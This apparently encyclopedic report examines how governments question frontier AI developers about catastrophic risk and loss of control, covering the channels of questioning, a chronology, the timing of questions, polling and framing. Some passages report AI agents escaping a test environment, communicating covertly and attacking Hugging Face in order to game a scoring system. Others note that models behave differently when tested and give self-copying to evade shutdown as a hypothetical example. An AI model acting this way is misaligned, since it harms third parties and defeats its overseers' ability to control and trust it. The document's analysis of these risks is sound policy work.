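# How governments question frontier AI developers about catastrophic and long-term risk

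## Who questions AI companies, and what they can demand

Governments question AI companies about whether their systems could help someone kill on a large scale, disable services a country depends on, or escape the control of the people who run them. The questioning began in 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, when heads of government raised these dangers with chief executives in person. Governments now also use letters, hearings, laboratory tests of unreleased models and, in the European Union, demands for documents, backed by fines. Most of this still depends on the companies' consent. Federal oversight in the United States rests largely on voluntary measures, according to an Associated Press article that WPXI carried in December 2026, and the British institute that tests new models has no legal right to see them.

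### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, together with the agents built on them, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. An example from April 2026 is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which Computing covered in *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. Frontier developers are the companies that train such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. What counts as frontier AI changes every few months, so *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) for the World Internet Conference, defines the frontier by capability and sets no threshold of size or computing power. Anyone drafting a question has reason to do the same, because questions tied to a named model or a quantity of computing power soon go out of date.

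Catastrophic risk is the chance of very large-scale harm, such as a person with no laboratory training using a model's instructions to make a biological weapon. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), mandated by the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, records that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons.

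Long-term risk comes from systems more capable than today's, and it includes human extinction and the permanent loss of human control. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reported that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, in September 2026, put the chance that AI could pose a species-ending risk within ten years at more than 10%. "Long-term" refers to the gap in capability between today's systems and the dangerous ones, which, as his ten-year estimate shows, may arrive soon. A government can test for catastrophic risk by checking whether an existing model would help a weapons-maker, but it cannot test a model that nobody has trained, so for long-term risk it has to ask developers for research findings, forecasts and plans.

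Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. An example would be an agent that copied itself to computers its developer could not reach and kept running after the developer switched off the original. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence published before December 2025, judged that systems at that time lacked the capabilities to cause loss of control. The AI Security Institute (2026), or AISI, which tests frontier models for the British government, told the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, in a letter dated 29 November 2026 that on the current course AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them. It also called its view highly uncertain, in a passage that Burnham read to MPs and that LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reproduced.

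Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building more capable AI systems with little or no human involvement. A model designs, trains and tests its successor, which then does the same. In the same letter, AISI wrote that companies already use AI to build their next models and that the trend is accelerating. It did not claim to know whether this work could be done entirely without humans.

### What the companies know and governments do not

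A government can open an account with an AI company and test whatever is on sale, but much of what it needs to know about catastrophic risk is held inside the company. Developers know what data they used for training, what safety problems came up and how the model scored on internal tests. Bengio and colleagues found that much of this is not disclosed. They add that the leading companies have internal systems more capable than those they offer the public, so even a thorough examination of released products gives an outdated picture of what the companies have built. Outsiders also cannot rebuild a model to check it, because developing one at the frontier costs hundreds of millions of dollars. If the trend since 2020 continues, the largest training runs will cost over a billion dollars by 2027.

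Incident records are even scarcer. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries they studied had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. In the other countries, a government may learn that an agent has broken out of a test only if the company or the victim chooses to report it. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026, a UK parliamentary committee asked ministers in a published letter what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether they were adequate.

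Companies have legitimate reasons for some of this secrecy. Details of training data are trade secrets, and publishing them can make a model easier to attack. But Bengio and colleagues point to incentives that make a company a poor judge of its own models. Much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on third parties, while a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. Developers told a House of Commons inquiry in 2026 that they would not release unsafe models. According to the Society for Computers & Law's summary, *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, evidence to the inquiry showed that each company applies its own threshold for "unsafe" and decides whether its model meets it.

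Better access would achieve only so much, because the companies do not fully understand their models either. Developers cannot always predict what a new model will be able to do, and models have become more likely to detect that they are being tested and to act differently when they do. So "we don't know" will sometimes be the honest answer, and a questioner who assumes that every gap is concealment will misread it. The companies' limited understanding is also a reason for governments to do some of the measuring themselves. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, made that case in the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, arguing that the state should understand these systems as they develop and not after the fact.

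### Who asks

Heads of government have the easiest access to AI executives but very little legal power over them. On 28 November 2026 Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, chair of Google DeepMind. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he pressed both on what they were seeing in their own research, how concerned they were about the pace of progress and what governments should be doing. Either man could have declined to answer. Ministries are in much the same position. They can write to companies, negotiate access to models and draft bills, but they can compel only what existing statutes allow.

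Legislatures have stronger powers to obtain evidence. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) sets out the formal powers of one British committee, which include requiring written evidence and documents and examining witnesses. Committees of the US Congress can issue a subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents, and wilful refusal to comply is a crime. A British committee has no comparable power over a witness who stays abroad, which is a problem because most frontier developers have their headquarters in the United States.

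Specialists at testing institutes examine the models directly. Besides AISI, the main institute is the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which took a longer name in October 2026. Both work by agreement with developers, so they can ask for a model but cannot require developers to provide it.

Some governments have regulators that can compel AI companies to provide information. The European Commission's AI Office can require documents and information from companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, run its own evaluations and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. Britain has no equivalent. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the report of the Commons inquiry, lists ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of a statutory power to obtain access to a model. In the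 United States, the Federal Trade Commission can order companies to file reports, but its remit is consumer protection and competition, which only loosely covers questions about extinction.

Several American states have passed laws on AI issues that Congress has not addressed, and Congress has not settled whether federal rules should override those laws. A state can impose legal requirements on companies that do business there. A city council can hold a hearing and put testimony on the public record, but it has little power to change how a frontier developer trains a model.

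International bodies have no authority over companies and work through their member governments. Leaders discussed cooperation and common standards on an AI call that President Macron of France chaired on 9 November 2026, according to the UK government's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026). Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency in 2027. G20 members would then have to turn any promise in it into demands on companies.

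### The channels, from weakest to strongest

The same official may use several of these in turn. The order below follows what happens to a company that declines.

1. Invitation. A refusal costs some goodwill and perhaps a seat at the next meeting. King Charles III, who has no executive power, drew senior figures from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Nvidia to a house in Scotland in September 2026, and, as Chan (2026), in *The king and AI*, reported, asked them whether the world did not need "sufficient means of control before it is all too late". Prestige can fill a room, but nobody in it has to disclose anything.

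2. Letter. Written questions carry a date, and often a deadline, so a late or evasive reply becomes visible in a way that a vague remark over dinner does not. The penalty for silence is embarrassment. Legislators also write to their own ministers to find out what those ministers have asked the companies, as the British committee did after the Hugging Face incident.

3. Voluntary testing. The company lets a government institute examine a model, often before the public can use it. The government gets measurements of its own, while the company keeps control over which model it hands over and when. In September 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. Koopman (2026), in *White House tells AI giants to hold models back*, then reported that the White House had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from the institute. British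 ministers had no legal power with which to answer.

4. Threatened subpoena. A committee with the power to compel witnesses invites them first, and both sides know what may follow a refusal. Most witnesses come at this stage, which spares the company a public fight and the committee a slow legal one. How much the threat is worth depends on the committee's reach. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta received a summons to an urgent hearing of the British Parliament in September 2026, as Koopman (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic summoned to parliament as AI fears grow*, reported, but three of those four are American companies.

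5. Binding request. A statute obliges the company to answer and sets a penalty if it does not, or if it answers falsely. The AI Office's demands are the clearest case. A request of this kind reaches only the information the statute covers, and a company's lawyers will read it as narrowly as they can.

6. Power to halt. A public body can stop a company from training, testing or selling a model. The AI Office holds part of this power, since it can have a model withdrawn from the European market, though the developer could go on using it in-house elsewhere. The Commons committee wants a new British regulator, separate from AISI, that could pause high-risk training, delay or prohibit a release and suspend a service already running. In Washington some lawmakers would require certain companies to preserve a "kill switch" for their own systems, which leaves a company's hand on the switch unless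 the law also says who may order its use.

Weaker channels on this list can be more useful than stronger ones. A chief executive may tell a prime minister in confidence something that no lawyer would allow in a formal reply, and a week of voluntary testing can reveal more about a model than a box of compelled documents. But the first three channels work best with the companies that have least to hide, and a company can stop cooperating through any of them just when a government most needs it. The stronger channels matter even when unused, because an executive who knows that the company could face a subpoena or a fine has more reason to answer a letter.

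### Chronology, May 2023 to December 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The White House and Downing Street hold separate meetings with heads of leading developers, and OpenAI's Sam Altman testifies to a US Senate subcommittee |
| July 2023 | Seven US companies give the White House voluntary commitments on AI safety |
| November 2023 | Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and the British and US governments set up testing institutes |
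| May 2024 | Governments at the Seoul summit agree to form a network of such institutes |
| August 2025 | The EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models begin to apply |
| April 2026 | AISI publishes its findings on the attack capability of Claude Mythos Preview |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face during an evaluation |
| 22 September 2026 | News breaks that the British Parliament has summoned OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta |
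| 29 September 2026 | President Trump and the heads of six technology companies sign a voluntary accord on AI |
| 18 November 2026 | A Commons committee publishes its list of ten gaps in British safeguards |
| 30 November 2026 | Burnham tells MPs that AI is at a "tipping point", and the government publishes AISI's letter |
| 4 December 2026 | Developers gather at Buckingham Palace for the release of ten principles, which WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* describes |

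## Deciding when to ask: capability gains, incidents and public attention

Governments have rarely chosen freely when to question frontier developers. Their questions have come in bursts, each a few weeks or months after an event they did not control, such as a product launch, a break-in or a resignation. Political scientists have a standard explanation for such bursts, and three waves of questioning since 2023 give some chance to test it.

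### How a problem reaches the agenda

The explanation comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon, who in the 1980s described policymaking as three mostly separate streams. The problem stream contains the conditions that people in government have come to think need attention. The policy stream contains proposals that specialists have worked on, often for years and sometimes without a problem to solve. The politics stream covers elections, changes of leadership and the public mood. Policy tends to change when the three streams meet, which Kingdon called a window of opportunity.

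*Classifying Problem and Solution Framing in Congressional Social Media* (2026) retells Kingdon's opening example, the creation of Health Maintenance Organizations in the early 1970s. Washington had long worried about public spending on health care. The head of a policy group had come across the idea of private, competing health insurers, and a window opened in which that idea could be linked to the worry about spending. Kingdon also separated agendas (what officials are paying attention to) from alternatives (the options they consider), because the two can develop differently. A shock can therefore draw a minister's attention to AI without giving the minister anything useful to ask.

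He based the account on the United States, and it fits some other countries less well. In the Gulf monarchies, according to *AI Governance in the GCC States* (2025), top-down directives drive all three streams. For Britain and the United States, the account implies a testable prediction that an alarming event should lead to little action unless somebody has a proposal ready and a politician has a reason to take it up.

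### Spring 2023

Two earlier British episodes show how a missing stream can prevent prompt action. In 2018 a House of Lords committee proposed a global summit on AI ethics in London by the end of 2019, but it did not happen on that timetable. In 2019 Boris Johnson, then Prime Minister, asked the UN General Assembly whether AI would bring helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators", but his speech led to no immediate policy. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI regulation, describes a government then mostly concerned with bias and other harms from systems already in use.

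OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by early 2023 it had 100 million monthly users. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from 18 heavily visited English-language news sites in the six months before and after the launch. Their abstract gives a tenfold rise in coverage, but their monthly counts rise from 132 articles to 842, which is closer to sixfold. They also warn that the Google search they used to find the articles may favour recent ones. Coverage shifted towards danger and towards what experts and political leaders said.

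OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. That month the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training anything larger. The British government, in a white paper that month, still thought it "premature to take specific regulatory action" on such models. On 4 May, 51 days after the release of GPT-4 and 155 days after that of ChatGPT, the White House hosted the heads of leading developers. On 24 May Rishi Sunak, the Prime Minister, met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to Ritchie and colleagues, they discussed how severe the existential risk was and argued that Britain could lead an international summit. The Lords committee had suggested something similar five years before. In June, Sunak announced that a summit would take place.

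Kingdon's account fits this well. The problem came from ChatGPT. The available policies were an old summit proposal and a new £100 million taskforce, which was set up to strengthen Britain's own AI capabilities and which ministers later turned into AISI. Sunak had Silicon Valley connections and wanted a global role for Britain. But anyone who looks back at a successful initiative will find a problem, a proposal and a willing politician, so the failures of 2018 and 2019 are better evidence for the theory than the success of 2023.

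### April 2026

AI returned to the agenda without an accident, because of concern about Claude Mythos Preview's ability to attack computer systems. AISI published its findings on the model in April, and officials held a call with chief executives the same month, so less than 30 days passed between the trigger and the questions.

Public alarm about AI predated that month. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 March, reported more concern than excitement about AI, and a slight majority said it was developing faster than they had expected. Governments, however, were better equipped to question developers than in 2023. Britain now had a laboratory that could test the model itself, and officials already knew whom to call. The British government had learned of GPT-4 largely from the newspapers, but three years later it could base a question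 on its own test results.

### July to November 2026

The third wave began with an incident between 11 and 13 July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. At first neither company knew what had happened. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its August 2026 technical report. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a brief independent investigation on 26 August. It counted about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another but had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the attack's main aim was to find out how the test was scored.

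On 28 July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter as companies. It was easy to misread. As Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, pointed out, the signatories did not ask anyone to slow down now; they wanted the option to exist later. In Kingdon's terms they were adding to the policy stream, with a request specific enough for an official to ask about. (Which tools? How far along are they?)

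Members of Congress sent letters in August, and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September (some reports say the 9th, the date on the copy of his post in The Indian Express' *‘Gambling with our lives’*). Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge quantities of data. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His post received more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Evan Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10% in reply to Coxon.

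Coxon's claims were narrower than the headlines. According to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he told CNN that current models carry no risk of extinction, and that he feared later systems improving themselves faster than people could supervise them. He had been at Anthropic for four months, too short for his shares to vest, and he said he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat a competitor. His account is therefore good evidence of what researchers say in private, but weaker evidence of misconduct. He later testified at a public hearing.

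ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that within about a week of Coxon's resignation, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had all said AI development needed to slow down. News of the British Parliament's summons to four developers came on 22 September. Burnham made his "tipping point" statement on 30 November, 83 days after the resignation and 137 days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

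| Trigger | Sign of rising attention | Government question | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | Six- to tenfold rise in news coverage | White House meeting, 4 May 2023 | 155 days |
| GPT-4, 14 March 2023 | Pause letter, March 2023 | White House meeting, 4 May 2023 | 51 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | AISI's findings, April 2026 | Call with chief executives, April 2026 | Under 30 days |
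| Hugging Face disclosure, 16 July 2026 | Employees' letter, 28 July 2026 | Congressional letters, August 2026 | 16 to 46 days |
| Coxon's resignation, 8 September 2026 | Company heads back a slowdown by 16 September | News of the British summons, 22 September 2026 | 14 days |

The lags seem to shorten, as one would expect when governments acquire staff, contacts and a laboratory, but they depend heavily on which starting point is chosen. The British summons came 68 days after the Hugging Face disclosure, a longer lag than the White House's after GPT-4.

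### Public opinion and public attention

Changes in public opinion explain less of this timing than politicians tend to assume. Pew Research Center (2026) has repeatedly asked Americans how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel. The share more concerned than excited rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023 and has hardly changed since, at 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in late June 2026. The first wave therefore coincided with a large change in opinion, but this measure barely changed during the second. Gallup (2026) found more movement on a different question. The share who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026.

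Fear of the worst outcomes has been steady too. In May 2023, 61% of Americans thought AI could threaten civilisation, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 5 October 2026, 62% of registered voters thought AI could get out of control and put the future of humankind at risk. CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* described that as roughly the share found in August 2025, eleven months before the Hugging Face break-in. The 2023 poll asked a different population a differently worded question, so its similar result proves little, but none of these polls suggests that the public suddenly became frightened in the summer of 2026.

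The poll that politicians quoted most readily ran from 17 to 20 September 2026, less than two weeks after Coxon resigned. Ipsos questioned 1,277 US adults online, with a margin of error of 3 percentage points. According to Reuters' paraphrase in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. Fifty-five percent said slowing AI development would be a good thing, 13% said it would be a bad thing, and the rest were unsure or did not answer. On a different question, 73% also put safe and responsible development ahead of staying in front of the rest of the world, which 23% preferred. The share who saw AI's effect on society as negative rose from 36% in August to 39%. A three-point change between two polls of this size could be chance, even though newspapers can call the new figure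 a record.

Support for slowing AI development depends a good deal on the wording of the question. Just Capital's *People Worry AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) reported that 72% favoured pausing or slowing development "so that each model release could be evaluated more carefully", wording that includes a reason for the proposal. The Axios Harris poll of May 2025 offered a choice between getting AI right, even if slower, and moving fast with mistakes, which few people will defend. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reported that 77% chose the first. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported that 64% of respondents to an AP-NORC poll said "too fast" when asked simply about speed.

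The answers also conflict with each other. YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults between 16 and 18 September 2026 for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Most wanted AI to slow down but also thought the United States must develop it faster than China. A minister can find a majority for almost any question in these surveys and should quote the wording along with the number.

Answers can depend on who is asked, even when the wording is the same. The Center for AI Safety's statement of May 2023, signed by hundreds of researchers and company heads, said that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares two surveys that used the statement word for word. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed with it, compared with about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024.

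Opinion barely moved, but people probably paid more attention. In the September poll, 69% said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. That fits an old finding that news coverage influences which subjects people think about more than what they conclude. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) restates this finding and examines 74 Swedish newspaper opinion pieces on AI, published up to October 2023. Academics wrote 31 of them and politicians 14, which suggests that politicians were following a debate that others had begun.

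### What sets the date

Rising capability helped cause all three waves, but it cannot explain their timing on its own. Models improved throughout 2024 and 2025, while Pew's figures stayed flat and US federal policy moved towards deregulation. Capability seems to prompt questions when people outside the research world can see it. ChatGPT made it visible by being free to use, and AISI made Claude Mythos Preview's capabilities visible by publishing test results. April 2026 is the strongest evidence that capability prompts questions, since no disaster had come first.

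Incidents are a better explanation for the questioning in the summer of 2026. Before July, a sceptic could dismiss an agent escaping its test environment as hypothetical, but the July incident had a named victim. Governments do not always wait for an incident before asking questions, since nothing comparable preceded the meetings of May 2023.

It is harder to tell whether company warnings prompted governments to act, because the companies were often reacting as well. The extinction statement came out on 30 May 2023, after both the White House and the Downing Street meetings, so it cannot have caused either. In September 2026 the chief executives spoke up after an employee had resigned in protest. Executives clearly did influence the next step, since three of them pressed the summit idea on Sunak in person. That is a reason to note who proposed each item on a government's list of questions,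 because a company that helps to choose the problems may prefer ones for which it already sells a solution.

Elections explain the least about when governments question developers. Neither Britain nor the United States had a national election in the spring of 2023. The US midterms of 3 November 2026 made AI a campaign issue, but they also sent the House of Representatives into recess until November. Britain's Parliament summoned the companies even though no general election was due that autumn.

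Three waves are too few to separate these causes statistically, and each wave is on the list because questions followed. At most, the record suggests that growing capability creates the problem, a visible event determines when governments ask, and the proposals already available determine what they ask for.

### Attention that led nowhere

The pause letter of March 2023 had famous signatories and enormous coverage, but no developer paused. Britain's Labour Party promised "binding regulation" of the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto, won the election and repeated the promise in the King's Speech. A year later there was still no bill. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that ministers feared losing investment, especially from American companies that could easily go elsewhere.

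On 14 September 2026, days after the company heads had called for a slowdown, Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that US lawmakers had no consensus to match the apparent agreement among executives. The Speaker of the House talked of a "partnership" with the companies. Senators were negotiating a bill that OpenAI favoured, but Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups worried that it would let the industry police itself. Congress had passed nothing by early October. The voluntary accord that the President signed with the companies on 29 September included no consequence for breaking it, although 80% of Democratic voters and 61% of Republican voters told Reuters/Ipsos that they wanted stricter regulation.

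Counts of parliamentary attention need the same care. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2025* (2025) counted 1,557 mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries in 2023 and 1,889 in 2024, a 21% rise in a year without a comparable shock. But a mention may concern farm subsidies for AI tools rather than loss of control. Legislators can also discuss AI more while policy moves towards less regulation. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found more legislative activity at every level and a record number of AI bills passed by American states, while the federal government moved towards deregulation.

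In these cases the problem was visible and the public was broadly sympathetic, but either there was no agreed proposal or politicians had a competing reason to hold back, such as investment or rivalry with China. Asking questions requires much less agreement than passing laws. A single committee chair or minister can send a letter while attention lasts, and this may be the only response that public attention reliably produces.

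### How far AI moves while a government asks

The longer a government takes to question developers, the more capable AI models become in the meantime, and this growth can be estimated. METR measures AI progress by "time horizon", the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes in half its attempts. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2 to the power *t*/*d* in *t* months. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that the doubling time was roughly four months. At that rate, the horizon would grow about 1.4 times during a nine-week parliamentary inquiry. Over the twelve months that a government may spend preparing a summit, it would grow eightfold, for example from four-hour tasks to 32-hour tasks.

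The result is sensitive to the doubling time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR estimated it at 89 days since 2024, compared with roughly seven months since 2019.

| Doubling time | Growth over a nine-week inquiry | Growth over a year |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 1.6 times | 17 times |
| Four months | 1.4 times | 8 times |
| Seven months | 1.2 times | 3.3 times |

At any of these rates, an inquiry is still worth holding, but a summit agenda that names particular models will be out of date before the summit opens. Committees can allow for this by asking witnesses to update their evidence in the last week of the inquiry. Summit organisers can settle the general questions early and leave those about specific systems until the final month.

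The measure has serious limits. Nobody would trust a model with work it gets right only half the time, and the horizon at 80% reliability is much shorter. METR's tasks are mostly in software and have clear right answers, unlike a good deal of real work. In May 2026, METR warned that readings above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The best models had reached that point by then, so the recent part of the curve is partly guesswork. Task length also doesn't measure danger. A model with eight times the horizon is not eight times as likely to help someone make a biological weapon, because that depends more on what the model knows and how well its safeguards hold. Officials can use the arithmetic to estimate how quickly evidence goes out of date, but it is little help in predicting when a disaster might happen.

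### Asking early or asking after an incident

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying dilemma in 1980. While a technology is young, it is easy to change but hard to see what needs changing. By the time the harm is plain, change has become expensive. The British white paper of March 2023 called action premature, but that argument was about regulation. A bad law can hold back useful work for years, whereas a badly timed question uses up some staff time and perhaps a little credibility.

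Early questions have weaknesses. The company can call the scenario hypothetical, and often it will be right. Officials may not know enough to recognise an evasive answer, and fewer people will listen to a government that raises the alarm every few months. Sunak asked in 2023 how one could "write laws that make sense for something that we don't yet fully understand". His government built an institute, AISI, that could find out, acting on much weaker evidence than exists now. Without that early decision, AISI would have had no team ready to test Claude Mythos Preview.

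An incident gives the questioner specific facts to ask about. After July 2026, an official could ask OpenAI about particular agents on particular days and request the logs, and the company could no longer reply that such a thing had never happened. But evidence about incidents arrives slowly. METR's account of the Hugging Face attack came 44 days after the attack ended, and anyone who wrote to OpenAI before then had to rely mainly on what the two companies chose to disclose. An incident can also draw attention away from other risks. A legislature that spends its autumn on agents escaping from tests may not ask about biological weapons.

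The larger objection to waiting is that it works only for harms a society can survive. Nick Reese, a former US homeland security official, told the Associated Press that people do not tolerate airline crashes but do tolerate significant AI failures. Aviation became safe partly because investigators could learn from each crash before the next one. After a permanent loss of control over AI, there would be no chance to apply the lessons. The Hugging Face break-in was useful to governments because it was a near miss, or what Coxon called a "warning shot", serious enough to examine and small enough to recover from. But few countries have stable arrangements for hearing about near misses, so a government that waits for one may never learn that it has happened.

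For catastrophic and long-term risk, then, the case for asking early is stronger than the case for waiting, provided that the first questions require little work and the government repeats them as the evidence improves. Governments can also draft most of the questions they will need after an incident in advance: which system was involved, when the company found out, whom it told, and what it has changed since. A committee can then send them in the first week, before the company has settled on its account of what happened and while newspapers are still interested in the reply.

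## Choosing the grounds: extinction, national security, rivalry or economic trust

A minister who questions a frontier developer has to give a reason, and that reason affects which department sends the question, who at the company answers it and what counts as a satisfactory reply. Political scientists call this choice framing, which means emphasizing one aspect of a subject so that some problems and remedies get attention and others are overlooked. The stated reason need not be the real one. A government may talk about safety when it mainly wants investment, or about growth when it is frightened but its audience prefers to hear about growth.

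### Six motives and the questions they produce

| Motive | A question it leads to | What an official with only this motive may not ask |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting the public | Could this model help a novice make a biological weapon, and which outsiders have checked? | What a delay would cost |
| Guarding secrets | Who can copy the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model)? | Whether the model is dangerous in its owner's hands |
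| Keeping a lead over rivals | How far behind are Chinese developers, and what would slow you down? | Whether speed adds to the danger |
| Attracting investment | What would persuade you to build here? | Anything that might send the company elsewhere |
| Buying the technology | What can the model do for us, and which uses will you refuse? | What it does for everyone else |
| Answering voters | What will happen to jobs, children and electricity bills? | Dangers that voters have not heard of |

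Most governments have several of these motives at once. The New Indian Express reported that in September 2026 lawmakers in Washington faced growing pressure from voters who feared for their jobs, and that data centres had become an issue in midterm races in both parties. The President, meanwhile, wanted to outpace China.

Governments have some support from voters for asking about safety. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a conjoint experiment in seven countries, in which people chose between invented packages of rules whose features varied at random. On average, respondents preferred safety to innovation, government authority to private authority, and international rules to national ones. People who saw AI as a high risk supported regulation more, but trust in technology firms made no significant difference. A minister therefore doesn't need to wait until the public loses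 trust in the companies before asking them about safety.

### When the overseer is also a customer

The buying motive conflicted with the others in early 2026, when the US Department of Defense had a dispute with one of its suppliers, Anthropic. Six senators who sided with the company, including Mark Warner and Mark Kelly, described the dispute in letters dated 25 March, published by Senator Warner's office (2026). They wrote that the company wanted a written restriction on the use of its models for fully autonomous weapons or bulk surveillance of Americans, but that the department refused and insisted on "any lawful use". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk to national security. The senators said the law reserves that label for adversaries who might sabotage or subvert a system.

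A serious argument for the department's position is that an elected government answers to courts and voters for how it uses force, while a supplier with a veto over lawful uses would hold part of that authority without answering to either. The senators touched on this worry when they asked, in their last question, whether a company's usage policy gave it special capabilities to "control, oversee, second-guess, impede, or intervene in" military decisions. But they also argued that suppliers could reasonably insist on their own safeguards until Congress set binding rules for military AI.

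The senators wrote to OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and xAI, not to Anthropic. The three companies had reportedly accepted the "any lawful use" standard in principle, and each was given nine days to answer nine questions. The senators asked which models the company had supplied, and on which classified systems. They asked whether anyone had trained or tested the models to use lethal force without human oversight, and with what results. They also asked whether the contract required a human "on the loop", meaning a person who supervises an autonomous operation and can step in, and whether the company would tell Congress about unlawful use or was barred by its contract from doing so.

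These questions were as much about the Pentagon as about the companies that supplied it, because the legislators doubted that the department would tell them how it used AI. They introduced themselves as supporters of military modernisation and wrote about national security, legal risk and public trust, but never mentioned extinction. A defence contractor would find it hard to dismiss the concerns they raised as science fiction.

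The dispute also shows how a government can lose companies' candour by being both their overseer and their customer. To oversee them, it needs them to admit what their models do badly and which uses they consider unsafe, but as a buyer it may want those same uses and can punish a supplier that refuses. Other developers saw what happened to Anthropic and have a reason to be less frank. Relations later improved a little, at least socially. Huo reports in *Trump hosts tech executives as administration doubles down on AI* that Trump had dinner with Dario Amodei on the Sunday before a White House gathering of technology executives on 29 September. A government can reduce the conflict by keeping procurement officials out of safety inquiries, though companies may still suspect that the two offices talk.

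### Loss of control and extinction

Andy Burnham chose these grounds when he appeared before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs, on 30 November 2026. He said that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months" (Associated Press, 2026) and that Britain would use its year leading the G20 to seek human control "at every level" of AI development.

Few American legislators have talked this way. *What Washington says about AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used one AI model to search for public statements by every member of Congress and another to score them. It found that few members had publicly taken artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most intellectual work) seriously, and that those who had did not differ in ideology from the rest. This method gives a rough guide at best, but the results fit with *Framing contestation and public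 influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024), which named economic, geopolitical and ethical framings, but not extinction, as especially prominent in US AI policy.

Heads of government have talked with chief executives on these grounds, and several of the executives describe the risk in the same terms. The grounds are less effective for obtaining documents, because a company can answer a worry about future systems with forecasts alone. Better questions concern early signs of the same danger, such as whether an agent has evaded monitoring and how long the company took to notice. Governments can also ask who has the authority to shut the system down and when they last practised doing it.

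Talk of extinction also leaves out harms from AI that works as its user intended, including fraud, surveillance and job losses. A government that asks only whether people will keep control of AI may overlook the question of who will have that control.

### Cyberattacks and biological weapons

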